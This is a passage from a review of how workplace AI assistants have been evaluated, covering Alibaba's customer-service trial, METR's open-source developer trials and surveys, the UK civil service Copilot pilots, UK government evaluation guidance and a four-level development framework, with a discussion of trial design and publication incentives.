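| Outcome | Customers lose patience, give lower ratings and come back sooner | Ratings, response times and repeat contacts |

The study therefore went beyond comparing subgroups, but it measured only the behavioural part of the mechanism. Top agents' time away in the final stage of a chat would rise by an estimated 27% if they went from never using the assistant to always using it. They used it in about 18% of chats, so the real increase was nearer 5%. Most of the extra repeat contacts came within ten minutes, which fits with customers feeling abandoned.

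Ni and colleagues also looked for evidence of two other explanations. The assistant's diagnoses matched the final record about as often for top agents as for others, so worse advice seems unlikely. Top agents also used the assistant less than anyone else, which counts against heavy reliance, though they may still have used it at the wrong moments.

Alibaba could test directly whether switching between chats explains why the assistant lowered top agents' ratings, by randomly limiting some of them to one chat at a time. If the assistant still lowered their ratings as much, switching wouldn't be the explanation.

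### Software developers

*Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity* (Becker, Rush and colleagues, 2025) reports a trial by METR, an organisation that measures what AI systems can do. Sixteen experienced developers of open-source software, whose code anyone can read and reuse, first listed real tasks from their own projects. The researchers then decided at random, with equal odds, whether the developers could use AI for each task. Listing the tasks first matters because a developer with AI might otherwise split one job into three and appear more productive.

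The developers expected AI to cut their time on tasks by 24%, and economists and machine-learning experts predicted larger savings. AI instead increased the developers' time by 19%, but afterwards they still believed that it had saved them 20%.

The researchers labelled 143 hours of screen recordings to find out why developers were slower with AI. Developers using it spent less time writing code and looking things up, but more time writing prompts, waiting for answers and checking them. Of 21 possible explanations, five had some support. One was that the developers knew their projects well, after five years on average. They slowed down more on tasks they knew better. The trial was too small to test such subgroups properly, and Becker and colleagues say that their results are compatible with large time savings on new projects or unfamiliar code.

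In a follow-up, METR (2026) tested newer tools that can carry out longer tasks on their own, with a similar design and more developers:

| Start of trial | Main tools | Developers | Change in time (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| February 2025 | Cursor with Claude 3.5 and 3.7 Sonnet | 16 | 19% longer (2% to 39% longer) |
| August 2025 | Tools such as Claude Code and Codex | 10 from the first trial | 18% shorter (38% shorter to 9% longer) |
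| August 2025 | Tools such as Claude Code and Codex | 47 new recruits | 4% shorter (15% shorter to 9% longer) |

METR thinks AI probably sped developers up by early 2026, but considers the new figures unreliable. Some developers wouldn't take part because they didn't want to do half their work without AI. Between 30% and 50% of participants held back some tasks for the same reason. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which made refusing easier.

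Suppose, for example, that developers have 100 two-hour tasks, and AI halves the time on 40 of them but makes no difference to the rest. The true time saving is 20%. If the developers keep 20 of the 40 tasks that AI helps with out of the trial, the measured saving will be only 12.5%. The better people think an assistant is, the harder this kind of trial is to run. METR suggests shorter trials with higher pay, or giving everyone fixed tasks, but fixed tasks are less like real work.

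Surveys cost less than trials, but the first trial gives reason not to take their figures literally. METR (2026) asked 349 technical workers between February and April about the tools they were using. The median respondent reported working three times as fast, but median estimates of the increase in the value of their work were only 1.4 to 2 times. Speed can increase more than value because AI makes it easy to do unimportant work, such as building an interactive dashboard for data that needed only a simple chart. METR's own staff, who knew about the earlier gap between believed and measured effects, gave the lowest estimates of value.

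METR (2026) also estimated time savings from 5,305 records of seven employees' work with Claude Code in January. It used a language model to estimate how long each task would have taken without AI. The estimated time savings ranged from a factor of 1.5 to 13, depending on the person, and METR treats them as a soft upper limit on the real gain.

None of these figures include the time colleagues spend reviewing the code. *Vibe Coding* (2026), a review of the evidence on AI coding, cites logs from the company Faros AI that cover 22,000 developers up to May 2026. Individual output had risen, but review time, bugs and incidents had grown several times faster. The developers used a mixture of tools and there was no randomised comparison, so AI may not be responsible for all of this. Still, a company that tracked only how quickly each developer finished could easily miss a growing review queue.

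### Copilot in the civil service

Two British evaluations of Microsoft 365 Copilot, an assistant built into Word, Outlook and other office software, covered the same three months at the end of 2024. According to the Government Digital Service's *Microsoft 365 Copilot Experiment* (2025), 20,000 staff in 12 public bodies received it. The 7,115 who answered a survey estimated that it saved them an average of 26 minutes a day, and 82% of users didn't want to go back to working without it. The survey had no comparison group.

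One of the 12 bodies, the Department for Business and Trade, ran its own evaluation. *The Evaluation of the M365 Copilot Pilot* (2025) found small time savings on most kinds of task but no evidence that they improved productivity. The evaluators asked staff to keep a diary for a week, and sensibly corrected their estimates of the time saved. If somebody spent 15 minutes on a picture that they wouldn't have made without Copilot, or that they didn't use, the evaluators counted those minutes as lost.

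The department also watched six people with Copilot and five without it do particular tasks. Computing's *UK government trial of Microsoft 365 Copilot reveals no clear productivity boost* reports that making slides took over seven minutes less with Copilot, but the slides were worse and needed corrections. Pivot to AI's blog post *UK government productivity not enhanced by Copilot AI*, which is hostile to the technology, adds that spreadsheet analysis was slower and worse. With only 11 people, one careless or unusually quick participant could have produced either result.

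The evaluations conflict less than their headlines suggest, because civil servants, like doctors with scribes, may not use the time they save to do more work. The department's finding of "no evidence" is also weaker than it sounds, because its main check on wider productivity was to ask a few colleagues without Copilot whether they had noticed any improvement.

The department gave about 70% of the 1,000 licences to volunteers and, to make the pilot more representative, gave the rest to randomly chosen staff. If it had also measured the work of a random sample of the staff it didn't choose, it could have compared the two groups, as in a proper trial, at little extra cost.

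### When the UK government asks for a trial

*Guidance on the impact evaluation of AI interventions* came out in December 2024, around the time the Copilot pilots ended. It supplements the Magenta Book, the Treasury's general handbook on evaluation. It advises evaluators to look for a feasible experiment first, because an organisation can easily switch software on for some people and not others. Evaluators can randomise who gets the tool, when they get it, or who is trained and encouraged to use it. If the tool is already in use, they can look for a comparison group and use a method such as difference-in-differences.

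Evaluators can use theory-based methods when this isn't enough. If a department introduces a chatbot while redesigning its whole website, for example, they might use contribution analysis, which gathers several kinds of evidence on whether a tool helped cause a change. If they can't predict the effects, they can use outcome harvesting, which collects the changes people have noticed and works backwards to their causes. Realist evaluation suits questions about how a tool works and for whom. Any of these methods can be combined with a trial, but alone they don't give a precise estimate of the effect.

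For tools that keep changing, the guidance recommends small tests before launch, quick evaluations after each important change, and a full evaluation repeated from time to time. It also recommends that reports name the model. This is reasonable advice, but evaluators have to judge how much change calls for a new full evaluation. A trial also requires a stable tool, and few assistants would qualify unless the supplier agreed to freeze the version.

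An invented trial in the guidance illustrates a different danger. Grant officers with an AI fraud checker reject 10% of 20,000 applications, while officers without it reject 5% of another 20,000. Appeals overturn the same share of rejections in both groups, and the guidance concludes from this that the tool probably didn't cause more legitimate applications to be rejected.

That conclusion doesn't follow. Suppose applicants successfully appeal against 10% of rejections both with and without the tool. If the number of wrongly rejected applicants rises from 100 to 200, the tool has still doubled the number of people wrongly refused a grant. The evaluators should have divided the number of successful appeals by the number of applications, not the number of rejections.

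### Four levels, and what happens between them

Evaluators in international development have a simpler scheme. IDinsight's *Bringing implementation science to AI* describes four levels of evaluation proposed by the Center for Global Development, J-PAL and The Agency Fund:

1. Is the model accurate, reliable and unbiased?
2. Can people understand and use the product?
3. Does it change what users do?
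4. Does that improve people's lives?

IDinsight, a non-profit that advises on development programmes, argues that this approach focuses too narrowly on the user. A midwife might use an AI tool perfectly to identify dangerous pregnancies, but refer the women to a hospital that has no free beds. Other people may also change what they do. For example, teachers may prepare less for a topic because they think an AI tutor is covering it. Or the tool may not connect to existing records, so nobody acts on its warnings.

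IDinsight therefore wants a process evaluation before any trial at the fourth level, with the trial going ahead only if delivery is good enough. This could avoid spending a lot of money on trials of tools that staff never had a fair chance to use. But a team might fix every problem at its trial sites and then measure an effect that ordinary buyers won't get. Penda's coaching and rankings raise the same concern. Evaluators can reduce this risk by recording what support each site received and what it cost.

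Many organisations don't work through the levels in order. For *How AI evaluation works in practice*, Fuletra and You (2026) interviewed teams that build or use AI in health, justice and public services. The teams usually started with whatever worried them most. Cliniva, a women's health service, took a rough WhatsApp chatbot straight to users to find out whether they wanted one at all. Small teams also relied on early signs, such as whether patients took their medicine, because they couldn't afford a trial lasting years. Early signs are a sensible way to decide what to fix next, but the Kenyan results suggest caution in treating them as proof of better health.

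### Objections from outside medicine

Firms rarely have an outcome that everyone agrees on the way doctors agree on survival. A call centre's managers may want shorter chats, while its customers want refunds and its agents want fewer angry customers. Even "productivity" in a software team can mean more code or more useful code.

A partial answer is evaluability assessment, a short check before an evaluation of whether it could produce a useful answer. The UK guidance has a list of conditions for a trial that can serve this purpose. Applied to the business department's Copilot pilot, it might look like this:

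| Condition | Assessment |
|---|---|
| Is it clear who gets the tool? | Yes, UK-based staff |
| Are the outcomes well defined? | Only partly, since a lawyer and an accountant produce different things |
| Can evaluators randomise it? | Yes, the department already chose some licence holders at random |
| Will the tool stay the same? | Probably for three months, if Microsoft agreed |
| Are there enough people? | For a large average effect, but not for comparing many professions |
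| Is randomising ethical? | Probably, since there weren't enough licences for everyone |

The department would have seen from the second row what to settle before it issued any licences. It could have chosen one common task, such as writing briefings for ministers, and had experts mark the briefings without knowing who had used Copilot. But an assessment like this can't resolve a real conflict of interests, so if managers care about speed and customers care about refunds, the evaluators need to report both.

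Unofficial use is a more practical obstacle. DX, which sells tools for measuring developers' work, states in a contents heading of an industry report that "shadow AI" continues among developers, though this is weak evidence of how common it is. The refusals METR encountered suggest that forbidding AI in a comparison group may not work for long. One alternative is to let everybody use what they like and randomise who gets encouragement, such as a training course.

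That gives a fair comparison, but it can take a very large number of people. If the course raises use of the assistant from 50% to 70%, only a fifth of the group changes its behaviour. The average effect is then about a fifth of what it would be in a trial comparing full use with none, so the trial needs roughly 25 times as many people. This might suit a company with 50,000 staff, but a firm with 200 would do better to ask people what they already use and measure the benefit of switching to the official tool.

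Companies also have little reason to publish bad results. If a firm finds that its assistant makes good staff perform worse, publishing the result lets competitors learn from it without paying for their own trial. A supplier has even more to lose. Alibaba did allow its result for top agents to appear in a paper that two of its employees co-wrote, but it had given the assistant to every agent the day after the trial ended, which left almost no time to act on the finding first.

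A staged rollout makes evaluation inexpensive enough to be worthwhile even for a firm that never publishes the results. Few firms can train everyone in the same week, and drawing lots for the order adds almost no expense. A shortage of trainers staggered the rollout at the firm in Brynjolfsson and colleagues' study, which provided much of this benefit. However, managers chose the order, and the agents who eventually got the tool had already been more productive than those who never did.

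The comparison lasts only until the last group gets the tool, so a two-month rollout provides little evidence about loss of skill or staff turnover. Other firms learn nothing from the comparison if the results stay private. Large customers could ask for the right to publish when they negotiate a contract, and public bodies could make publication a condition of buying an assistant. A small firm has less bargaining power and may have to rely on results from workplaces quite unlike its own.
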